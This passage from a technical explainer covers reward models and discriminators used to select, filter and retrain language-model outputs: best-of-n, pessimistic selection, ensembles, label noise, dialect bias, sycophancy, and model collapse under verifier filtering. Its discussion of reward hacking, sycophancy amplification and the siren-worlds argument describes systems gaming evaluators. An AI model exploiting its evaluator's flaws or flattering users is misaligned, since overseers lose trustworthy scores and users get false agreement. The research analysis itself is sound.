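The user chooses β, and larger values make the selection weaker. The algorithm draws n outputs and uses them to find the λ that makes the average weight 1. It then picks one output by rejection sampling, with acceptance probabilities proportional to the weights.

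If four equally likely outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β is 0.2, then λ is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The algorithm returns the best-scoring output 75% of the time and the second-best 25% of the time. Drawing more samples brings the results closer to this distribution without making the selection stronger.

The straight line protects against badly overrated outputs. In the earlier example, tilting returns an output with an original probability of one in a million and a score 20τ above the rest 99.8% of the time. With β equal to τ, InferenceTimePessimism makes that output only 21 times as likely as it was originally, or about 21 in a million.

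Huang and colleagues used a weak reward model, OASST, to choose among Phi-3-Mini's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 8,192 samples, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest of their four reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences in the full comparison weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, the new method, because the researchers chose the best β for it but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples.

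In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) present a method that penalises individual outputs for being unfamiliar. They argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it discourages all unusual outputs, including good ones that the reward model scores correctly.

A method called caution trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the generator's typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so its prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts but no human labels.

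Yu and colleagues tested caution with a different generator, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the same OASST reward model. On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With caution, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. They also tried the method on harder math problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard) without retraining the network.

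| Accuracy at n = 512 | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder tests, the system did better when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking answer. This supports the view that the reward model misled the selection, but it also means much of the gain came from avoiding a bad reward model. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty for unfamiliar answers demotes a wrong answer that also ignores the required format, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. Such a penalty would be a poor choice for a task where the best answers are unusual, such as finding a new kind of proof.

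A more accurate prediction network can make caution less effective. The networks that best reproduced the reward model's activations gave lower final accuracy than simpler ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the more accurate networks also predicting well on unfamiliar answers.

### Using several reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. It can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 6, 6, 10, 6 and 6, and all give another answer 6.5. Averaging ranks the first answer higher, 6.8 to 6.5, because of one high score, while taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, 6.5 to 6.

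This protection depends on the models making different mistakes. If all five give a long, empty answer an 8 and a good one a 7, all of these rules pick the empty answer. The models are quite likely to share mistakes when they start from the same pretrained network or learn from the same comparisons. If the labellers tended to prefer long answers, each model can learn that preference, and training more models on the same labels won't remove it.

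To see how much this matters, suppose again that quality and each model's error are normal and vary equally. Choosing the best of 100 outputs by average score gives these results, in standard deviations of quality:

| Ensemble | Errors independent | Half of each model's error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five models | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited models | 2.51 | 2.05 |

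Selecting with a large enough ensemble would work as well as selecting by true quality if the models' errors were independent. But if the models share half of their error variance, five of them give most of the improvement that any number could.

Aouad and colleagues list robust ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. A paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), makes a more limited claim in its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward hacking means gaining score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

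### Is the fault in the checking or in the maximising?

All of these remedies keep the discriminator and change how the system uses its scores. An older dispute in AI safety is about whether the main problem is how the scores are used or that the discriminator isn't good enough.

According to the siren-worlds argument, the maximising causes the problem. The argument concerns a search through possible futures for the one that best passes inspection. A whole future is too complicated to inspect completely, so some futures, called siren worlds, would seem irresistible while hiding terrible suffering. Others, called marketing worlds, hide no deliberate evil but are optimised to seem good at the expense of being good. The thought experiment begins with a hostile AI that designs a siren world, but no designer is needed, because such futures are already among the possibilities and a thorough enough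 search will find them.

A maximiser picks the future that does best on inspection, so a future that puts all its resources into appearances has an advantage over one that uses some of them to improve people's lives. This is true even if good futures outnumber siren worlds, as they may, since making people happy is easier than making them miserable and hiding it. Their greater number would help if the search chose at random among the futures that pass inspection.

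The proposed alternative is to satisfice, which means accepting any option that is good enough. If 1,000 options pass a demanding inspection but the highest-scoring one is actually bad, a maximiser always picks it, while a random choice among the 1,000 picks it 0.1% of the time. Searching fewer options also lowers the risk, but may turn up nothing good. Choosing n in best-of-n sampling involves the same trade-off.

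A related but stronger argument is that no AI should be designed with the goal of finding whatever an evaluator rates highest. A pupil who wants high marks may do the same work for years as one who wants to learn. If both become much cleverer than the teacher, only the pupil who wants high marks has a reason to look for answers that fool the teacher. According to this argument, a better evaluator won't solve the problem, because even an evaluator for something as simple as making diamonds would have flaws that a powerful search could find. People could still use an evaluator's scores in training under this argument, as long as the trained system doesn't have high ratings as its goal.

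One response is to improve the evaluator along with the generator, since checking an output is usually easier than producing one. But that advantage may disappear when the generator has information about how the evaluator works and searches for plans that exploit it.

Another reply is to choose at random from the top few percent of some trusted distribution, a method called quantilising. Critics ask where the trusted distribution would come from and who would set the cutoff. For a language model, the generator's own distribution before any selection is a natural candidate. Choosing at random from its top 1% would make any output at most 100 times as likely as before, but it would still often return bad outputs if most of that 1% were bad.

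The argument's defenders also accept that the problem is a matter of degree. Someone choosing among three research projects may overrate one, but the mistake will rarely be a disaster. The danger comes from searching a huge space of options very thoroughly.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that both sides are partly right about ordinary selection, because errors in the reward model make some loss unavoidable and the selection method can add more. They prove that in the worst case every selection method loses at least ¼√(Cε²), where ε is the reward model's error and C measures how rarely the generator produces the good outputs we want. Only a better reward model or a better generator can reduce that minimum. But best-of-n can lose more than this even with the best possible n, because its worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Ignoring constants, if ε = 0.001,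 best-of-n would lose about 0.01 and InferenceTimePessimism about 0.001, so most of best-of-n's loss would come from how it maximises.

None of these experiments tests a generator that deliberately searches for its evaluator's flaws. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their study were too weak to do this, and they warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

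## How do flaws in the training labels reach the outputs?

Some of the errors that selection exploits come from the people or models that labelled the training data. Suppose annotators who don't know African American English read friendly messages in that dialect and mark them as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels will give the dialect a higher toxicity score. A system that uses this classifier to select or steer outputs will then produce fewer harmless messages in the dialect, although nobody intended this.

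### Random errors and errors tied to a feature

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of two points in the Bradley–Terry model. If 20% of the labels flip at random, A wins only 73% of the recorded comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them learns a gap of about one point. A still scores higher, so best-of-n would choose it over B, but tilting would favour A less strongly than it would with the correct labels.

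The main cost of random error is that training needs more data. With 20% of labels flipped, it takes nearly three times as many comparisons to detect a slight preference. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect on training itself. Let q be the probability that an example's true label is "correct", and η the chance that the label flips. For a model that already predicts q perfectly, the average squared size of a training update is proportional to

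$$(1 - 4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

If an example's true probability of a positive label is q = 0.95 and the discriminator predicts exactly that, its expected squared error is 0.048 without flips and 0.129 when one label in ten is flipped. The error increases most on clear examples, because a flipped label contradicts a confident and correct prediction. At q = 0.5, flips don't change the expected error.

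In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program that flags suspicious labels to estimate error rates in five public preference datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in three datasets, 39% in the fourth and 48% in the fifth. The flags aren't confirmed errors, and many probably mark close calls or differences in taste, because a dataset of two-way choices with 48% of its labels flipped at random would contain almost no information.

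Pan and colleagues also point out that annotators disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so the error rate varies between examples. If annotators guess whenever they see an unfamiliar dialect, the discriminator may not learn to score the dialect lower, but it will learn little about which messages in it are good.

Labeling errors tied to a feature of the examples don't cancel out with more data. If annotators consistently mark down one dialect, a discriminator trained on more of their labels learns that bias more precisely.

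### How selection amplifies a small bias

Suppose a share p of the generator's outputs have a harmless feature, such as a dialect, and would score the same as the others if the labels were fair. Tilting at strength k multiplies each output's probability by e^(kr), where r is its score and k is 1/τ in the earlier notation. Let m be the average of e^(kr) over the outputs without the feature. If biased labels lower the score of every output with the feature by b, the average over those outputs is m·e^(−kb). After tilting, the odds of the feature are

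$$\frac{p\,m\,e^{-kb}}{(1-p)\,m} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-kb}$$

With b = 0.5 and k = 4, the odds are multiplied by e^(−2), or about 0.135. A dialect that made up 10% of the outputs falls to about 1.5%.

The bias that causes this is mild. Under the Bradley–Terry model, b = 0.5 means that annotators comparing two equally good answers choose the one in the dialect 38% of the time instead of 50%. The table shows how the same bias affects the outputs as tilting gets stronger.

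| Strength of tilting (k) | Share of outputs in the dialect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Best-of-n has a similar effect. If scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 reduces the dialect's share to about 3%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general result. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If a share p of the generator's answers agree with the user, tilting changes that share by

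$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ is the average of e^(kr) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over the others, and Z is the average over all answers. When a generator almost never agrees with a false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and tilting has little to amplify.

The formula also shows that a feature's average score can be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 1% score 2. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and tilting with k = 1 reduces their odds by 12%. But with k = 4, the few that score 2 raise the odds of agreement thirtyfold. Testing with weak selection could therefore make a reward model seem to discourage flattery when strong selection with the same model would increase it.

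Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the comparisons, since selection can amplify a bias in the scores but doesn't create it. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the generator's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its original level. In the dialect example, adding 0.5 to the score of every output in the dialect corrects the bias. Both corrections work only if someone has noticed the bias and can reliably identify the feature.

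### Toxicity classifiers and African American English

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with the labels used to train toxicity classifiers. First, crowdworkers who didn't know African American English often mislabelled it as toxic, as Sap and colleagues had reported in 2019. Second, many toxic comments target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" were especially common in the comments labelled toxic, and classifiers learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

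Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets to see how well the changed models predicted different kinds of language. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

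Stronger steering greatly widened the gap in the model's perplexity between dialects. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. At the strongest GeDi setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. Steering adjusts the probability of every token, so even a small bias per token adds up over a sentence.

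Human raters saw the same pattern in generated text. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, had the models continue them, and asked crowdworkers to compare the results with the original GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations were worse in topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African American English. They also tended to change the subject for these prompts.

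The labels don't explain the whole gap. GPT-2 was already worse at predicting African American English, and some of the general loss of quality probably came from steering tweet-style text with classifiers trained on news-site comments. But these causes alone don't explain why stronger steering would increase the gap so much.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) showed how an automatic measure can hide such losses. They removed toxic documents from a 1.4-billion-parameter model's training data, filtered its outputs, steered it with PPLM, and combined these methods, then scored the results with an automatic classifier. By this measure, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries on harmless prompts fell from 44% for the original model to 1% for the strictest combination.

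People agreed that the methods reduced toxicity overall, but after strong interventions they often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still scored as highly toxic. Some disagreement is expected, because wrong flags make up a larger share of all flags as toxic outputs become rarer. Suppose a classifier catches all toxic outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. When a tenth of the outputs are toxic, 92% of its flags are right, but when only one in 200 is toxic, about a third are right. Further attempts to lower the score would then mostly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues also found that the interventions disproportionately reduced the model's ability to handle text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, a loss the toxicity score doesn't measure.

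An early remedy was to train a fairer classifier. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained a toxicity classifier on several related tasks to reduce its bias against identity words, then used it as the reward to train a small GPT-2. They report that this method outperformed earlier ones on automatic measures, including for prompts about gender, race and religion. Given Welbl and colleagues' findings, human ratings would also be useful.

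### Do newer reward models have the same biases?

Reward models learn from preferences rather than toxicity labels, but they have related problems. For *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English, then tested 17 reward models on both versions. The models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better answer in African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher when a question in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

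All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American English. But the evidence was weaker for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of mostly social media posts, six models scored the mainstream versions higher, and nine scored the African American English versions higher. Those posts had no prompts, which makes them an unusual test for a reward model. The translated answers may also have scored lower partly because they sounded unnatural.

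Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models by changing the dialect of a reasoning problem while keeping the answer the same. Eight models had a significant dialect gap, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models gave higher scores to standard English for algorithm problems and to African American English for logic and planning. They also gave higher scores to words found only in the dialects when those words appeared in isolation.

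Yang's results show that reward models still react to dialect, but they are weaker evidence of which outputs a system would produce. A difference in scores between two versions of a question would matter mainly if the system compared scores across questions or used a fixed threshold. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test is more relevant to selection because it compares answers to the same prompt.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied biases unrelated to dialect: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one of these features while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then compared the choices of reward models and judges with those of human raters. The models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

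In 2,500 comparisons that the reward models had learned from, annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two used a list. In the experiment, the models preferred the version with the list 89.5% of the time. A reward model can strengthen a preference like this because, for a given pair, it always gives the same answer the higher score. If a list adds 0.64 points, as a 65.5% preference implies, the list version of two otherwise equal answers wins every time. Not all of the increase is an error, though, because human raters also liked the lists in the experiment, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs.

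The mismatch with human preferences was worse for jargon and vagueness. Annotators had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models ranked more than half of the jargon pairs differently from the human majority. Model judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant sycophancy in all five reward models it covers, though much less in the four newer ones than in the older one. Simple linear corrections to the models' internal activations didn't remove the sycophancy, because the direction that represents agreement overlaps with the one that represents quality.

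Written instructions don't guarantee unbiased labels either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model produced preference labels under a set of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to these labels still rewarded sycophancy. Because this reward model is a weighted sum of separate criteria, the researchers could see the positive weight on sycophancy and replace it with a penalty. The generators then became less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on types of text absent from training.

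Bias can also come from pretraining, the stage before a reward model learns from any comparisons. Yang draws on a paper by Christian and colleagues (2026) whose title states that reward models inherit value biases from this stage. Cleaning the comparisons would leave those biases in place unless the new labels contradicted them.

Correcting one bias can also cause other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an evaluation of two methods that both made scores depend less on length. However, they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators wanted the longer answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always loses. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering performance on a general benchmark.

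### Labels from sampled continuations

Step-by-step labels for reasoning are expensive, so many developers generate them automatically. They take a partial solution, have a model continue it several times, and count how many continuations reach the right final answer. A common rule labels the last step of the partial solution correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

This rule measures whether the sampling model can finish the problem from a given step, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two resulting errors. A wrong step passes if a continuation corrects the mistake, and a correct step fails if the rest of the problem is too hard for the sampling model.

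As with retries, each extra continuation gives a step another chance to pass. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step passes 57% of the time with 8 continuations and 81% with 16. A correct step with the same 10% success rate fails 43% of the time with 8 continuations and 19% with 16. More sampling therefore rejects fewer correct steps but accepts more wrong ones. Averaging the successes would stop scores from rising with the number of continuations, but both steps would still score about 0.1.

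Xie and colleagues used seven models to label solution steps automatically, sampling eight continuations per step, and compared the results with human labels. The automatic labels were right for only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger models weren't necessarily more accurate. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 67%. A stronger model can finish more of the correct solutions, but it may also recover from more mistakes and so label wrong steps as correct.

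Li and colleagues examined a visual reasoning dataset with 565,000 solutions and 3.2 million steps. Using 16 continuations per step, only 3.6% of the steps were labelled as wrong. They argue that steps with very few successful continuations act like wrong steps mislabelled as correct, because the successes often come from later corrections or other accidents.

### Correcting the labels and training around the noise

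Xie and colleagues first try to repair the labels. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question. If so, that continuation no longer counts as evidence that the step was right. This raised label accuracy from 66.5% to 69.3% for the sampling model used to build their training set.

They then train a reward model on the repaired labels and have it score the same steps again. Wherever its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again with the updated labels. The table shows the results on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, and the average accuracy on four benchmarks when each reward model chose among eight answers.

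| Reward model's training | ProcessBench F1 (out of 100) | Accuracy with best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original automatic labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Repaired labels | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Repaired labels and repeated relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The original labels were bad enough that selecting answers with a reward model trained on them lowered accuracy. Best-of-8 selection was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the generator's single most likely answer. The full method did better than both, but taking the most common of the eight answers reached 75.8% without a reward model. The method therefore improved error finding much more than it improved answer selection.

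Relabelling assumes that a label is more likely to be wrong when the reward model strongly disagrees with it. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after relabelling. But about 30% of the repaired labels still disagreed with the human labels, so this justification is weaker than the results.

Li and colleagues instead train on selected solutions, preferring those that contain both correct and incorrect steps and whose "correct" steps led to many successful continuations. When they trained a reward model from InternVL2.5-8B, a model that reads both text and images, a tenth of the data chosen this way gave results as good as the full dataset, with 95.5% less computation. However, this rule can discard correct steps from which the solution is difficult to finish, and a reward model trained without them may undervalue difficult reasoning. The theory behind the rule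 assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues acknowledge isn't true in practice.

Pan and colleagues apply a similar idea to preference data with a method called SelectiveRM. It fits the reward model to only part of the data, leaving out the examples whose labels conflict most with those of similar texts. If nine nearly identical answers have high ratings and a tenth has a low one, the method can leave out the tenth. They report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. The user has to choose what fraction of the data to keep, and the method works only if similar texts deserve similar ratings and most of those ratings are right.

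Those conditions don't hold when most annotators share a bias. Suppose 80 of 100 harmless messages in a dialect are labelled "toxic", and only the 20 read by people who know the dialect are labelled correctly. A method that removes inconsistent labels may discard those 20. Repeated relabelling has a similar weakness, because a model that has learned the bias will reproduce the biased labels and may overwrite the correct ones.

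Finding such a bias requires evidence from outside the dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues change one feature of an answer and ask people whether the answer got better or worse, which can reveal a bias even when all the training labels agree. If the feature is dialect, the judges would need to know the dialect, or they might repeat the original mistake. Xu and colleagues suggest changing how annotators label the data, and acknowledge that better annotation can cost more.

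## What happens when a generator is retrained on the outputs a discriminator accepts?

Filtering alone doesn't change the generator, but developers often train the next generator on the accepted outputs. The discriminator then filters the new generator's outputs, and the cycle can repeat many times. Unlike reinforcement learning, this method needs no score during training, only examples to copy. It can take a generator well beyond what its original data allowed, but each round also adds a little more of the discriminator's biases to the generator.

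### Retraining without a filter

Suppose a generator draws numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the correct mean is 0. Each round averages 100 of its numbers and uses the result as the next generator's mean. Each average differs from the current mean by about 0.1, and nothing corrects these errors, so after 100 rounds the mean has typically drifted by about 1.

Rare outputs can also disappear. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. A generator that exactly reproduces a training set without that output will never produce it again.

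Researchers call this degradation model collapse, and *SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence of it in image generators, code models and language models. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the term has no widely agreed definition. Many papers use it for a decline over several generations. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses it whenever a model trained on generated data does worse than the generator that produced the data.

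Larger samples slow the drift but don't make the generator better. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) presents a proof that a round of retraining can't improve the estimate without fresh information from the true distribution. A verifier can bring in outside information, even if it only accepts or rejects outputs.

### How good does the verifier have to be?

A generator may already produce good outputs that it can't identify. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1% of the true values. The model's default prediction was correct for 20.2% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%.

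Their theory covers a simpler task with two possible labels. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, f the wrong acceptance rate and g the wrong rejection rate. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples when (1 − p)(1 − g) is greater than pf, which means

$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1 + f/(1-g)}$$

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple classifier trained on unlimited data reaches 100% accuracy if p, the share of labels that are wrong before filtering, is below a threshold p\*, and 0% if it is above. With no filter, p\* is 0.5. A discriminator that accepts 10% of wrong labels and 70% of correct ones raises p\* to 0.875, so the classifier could learn the task perfectly even if 80% of the labels were wrong before filtering.

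This works because scattered errors cancel out over enough examples. Yi and colleagues object that treating generated data as noisy labels ignores how a real generator's outputs depend on its inputs. Errors tied to one kind of input don't cancel out.

In a harder test, Feng and colleagues had the generator predict the eigenvalues of up to 10 million new matrices, then trained a new model from scratch on its predictions. The verifier accepted every correct prediction and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones.

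Without a verifier, a model trained on 10 million generated examples, 50 times the generator's original training set, was still worse than the generator. About 80% of the answers in that dataset were wrong. More such examples only teach the new model to imitate the generator more closely, including its mistakes, and the imitation adds further errors. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled.

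The new model began to beat the generator at a p\* of about 0.65, so even a quite poor verifier can help. A verifier at that point accepts 54% of wrong predictions, and only about 32% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 20% before filtering.

Feng and colleagues say that 0.65 is close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts. But the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.80, so the match is loose. The theory also assumes two labels, whereas an eigenvalue prediction can be wrong in many ways. The experiment is much stronger evidence that p\* can rank verifiers than that the exact threshold is right.

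### Convergence to the verifier's centre

Yi and colleagues model a verifier that is wrong in a consistent direction. The true response to an input x is y = xᵀθ\* plus random noise, where θ\* is a list of unknown coefficients. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a response if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

The distance between θ_c and θ\* is the verifier's bias. A smaller radius r makes it reject more responses, and σ_c allows for noise. Each round generates responses from the current estimate, filters them and fits a new estimate to only the accepted ones. Yi and colleagues choose inputs along fixed perpendicular directions, so the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems.

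In one dimension, let the truth be 0, and let the verifier accept anything from −0.7 to 1.3, an interval centred at 0.3. The generator's standard deviation stays at 1, so only its mean m changes. With so many accepted outputs that chance errors are negligible, the next mean is

$$T(m) = m + \frac{\varphi(-0.7-m) - \varphi(1.3-m)}{\Phi(1.3-m) - \Phi(-0.7-m)}$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

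| Starting mean | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The generator that starts at 1.0 improves every round because the filter removes more of its high outputs than its low ones. The one that starts at 0.1 is already more accurate than the verifier's centre, and it gets worse every round. The one that starts at −0.5 improves greatly in the first round, then loses much of that gain. The acceptance rate does not reveal this decline, since it rises from 54% at the start to 67% after one round and 68% at the end.

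A more selective verifier makes the generator converge faster but doesn't change where it converges. Close to the centre, this verifier removes about 71% of the remaining distance per round, while one with an interval twice as wide would remove 23%.

Whether a single round helps depends on how good the generator already is. If the first generator's mean comes from n₀ real samples, its expected squared error is 1/n₀. After one round with n₁ accepted outputs, the expected squared error is approximately

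$$\frac{m_2}{n_1} + m_1^2 + \frac{m_2^2 + m_1 m_3}{n_0}$$

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the average error, the variance and the third central moment (a measure of lopsidedness) of the outputs that would pass if the generator were exactly right. In the example they are 0.21, 0.29 and 0.03. The first term is sampling noise, which vanishes as n₁ grows. The second term is bias, since even a perfect generator would move from 0 to 0.21. The third term is small because the filter pulls different starting estimates towards the same place, so random variation in the original sample matters less.

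Retraining on unlimited outputs accepted by a biased verifier reduces the expected squared error of a generator built on 10 real samples from 0.100 to about 0.054. With the same verifier, the error of a generator built on 100 real samples rises from 0.010 to about 0.046.

Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to θ_c from any starting point if the number of accepted outputs keeps growing from round to round. If the verifier is unbiased, θ_c is the true value, but the estimate takes many rounds to reach it even with unlimited outputs.

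This happens only if the interval has both a lower and an upper bound. If the verifier accepts everything above 0, the generator's mean rises from 0 to 0.80, then 1.17, then 1.40, and keeps rising without limit.

### Handwritten digits and news summaries

To test the theory on images, Yi and colleagues trained a small generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then retrained it for 40 rounds. A discriminator trained to tell real digits from generated ones scored the outputs, and the top 10% for each digit became the next training set. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images.

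With a discriminator trained on 60,000 real images, FID fell quickly before levelling off, with a best score of 21.2. A generator trained directly on those images scored 17.6. Retraining without a filter severely degraded the images. Weaker discriminators either gave smaller gains that stopped early or made the images worse. When the generator started with all 60,000 real images, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement, as one would expect if the gains come from information the generator lacks.

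A second measure, which tracks how well the generator accounts for real test images, reversed, as the theory predicts. It improved for roughly 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images (lower is better). FID did not reveal this decline, because it kept improving in the later rounds. Yi and colleagues explain that their discriminator favours sharp images and disproportionately rejects digits that are harder to generate.

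In another experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters was fine-tuned to summarise news, then retrained for 15 rounds on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Performance improved and then levelled off. Without filtering, performance fluctuated around its starting level and didn't collapse. The filter scored summaries against the human-written ones using the same measure as the final test, so this experiment can't show whether a language model converges to a biased verifier's centre.

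Feng and colleagues compared verifiers on a similar task, with Llama-2-7B as the generator. When they selected summaries by word overlap with human ones, the retrained model beat one trained on the full set of human summaries, though here too they used the same measure for selection and testing. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-3 assigned the highest probability worked no better than random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator. Selecting by Llama-2's own probabilities worked better, and the retrained model beat the original generator.

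Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to select summaries that were easy to learn from, whereas Llama-3's selections were less related to the quality of Llama-2's writing. The loop also used articles that Llama-2 hadn't trained on, which added new information without an outside verifier. The measured p\* predicted which verifier would work best, and developers can estimate it from labelled examples before retraining.

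### Repeated selection by preference

Image services often show a user several pictures and let the user pick one, and the picks can end up in later training sets. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies this loop. It models the chance that a user picks a picture as proportional to the exponential of the picture's score. With many candidates per choice, each round of retraining tilts the generator's distribution at strength 1, so t rounds are equivalent to tilting at strength t.

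Repeated retraining therefore turns a weak preference into a strong one. If happy endings score 0.1 higher than others, one round raises their odds by 11%, but 50 rounds multiply the odds by 148. If 10% of outputs had happy endings at the start, 94% would have them after those 50 rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a generator that produces only the highest-scoring outputs the first generator could produce, in their original relative proportions. In one experiment, the score was a classifier's confidence in its label for an image, whatever the label. Although this score wasn't designed to favour any type of image, the mix of types became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some types than others.

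A fixed pass-or-fail filter doesn't have this effect on a generator that can reproduce the accepted outputs exactly, because every output would pass after the first round and later rounds would change nothing. The generator in Yi and colleagues' theory keeps drifting because its standard deviation is fixed at 1, so it always produces some outputs outside the interval. Selection by preference keeps changing the mix of outputs until all the remaining ones have the same score.

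### Fresh data and changing verifiers

Mixing real data into each training set keeps the generator closer to the real distribution. In the one-dimensional example, where the real data has mean 0, the generator settles at 0.12 instead of 0.30 if half of each training set is fresh real data, and at 0.26 if only a tenth is. Passing the real data through the same filter would undo most of the benefit, and the generator trained on half real data would settle at 0.25.

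Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar limit for retraining on outputs that users prefer. If users choose between two candidates and a third of the training data is synthetic, the generator's KL divergence from the real data never exceeds 0.69 nats, provided the first generator matches that data. If users choose among four, the proof covers only synthetic shares below a quarter. Real data is a weaker defence when someone manipulates the choices. In experiments reported in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data didn't stop the manipulation.

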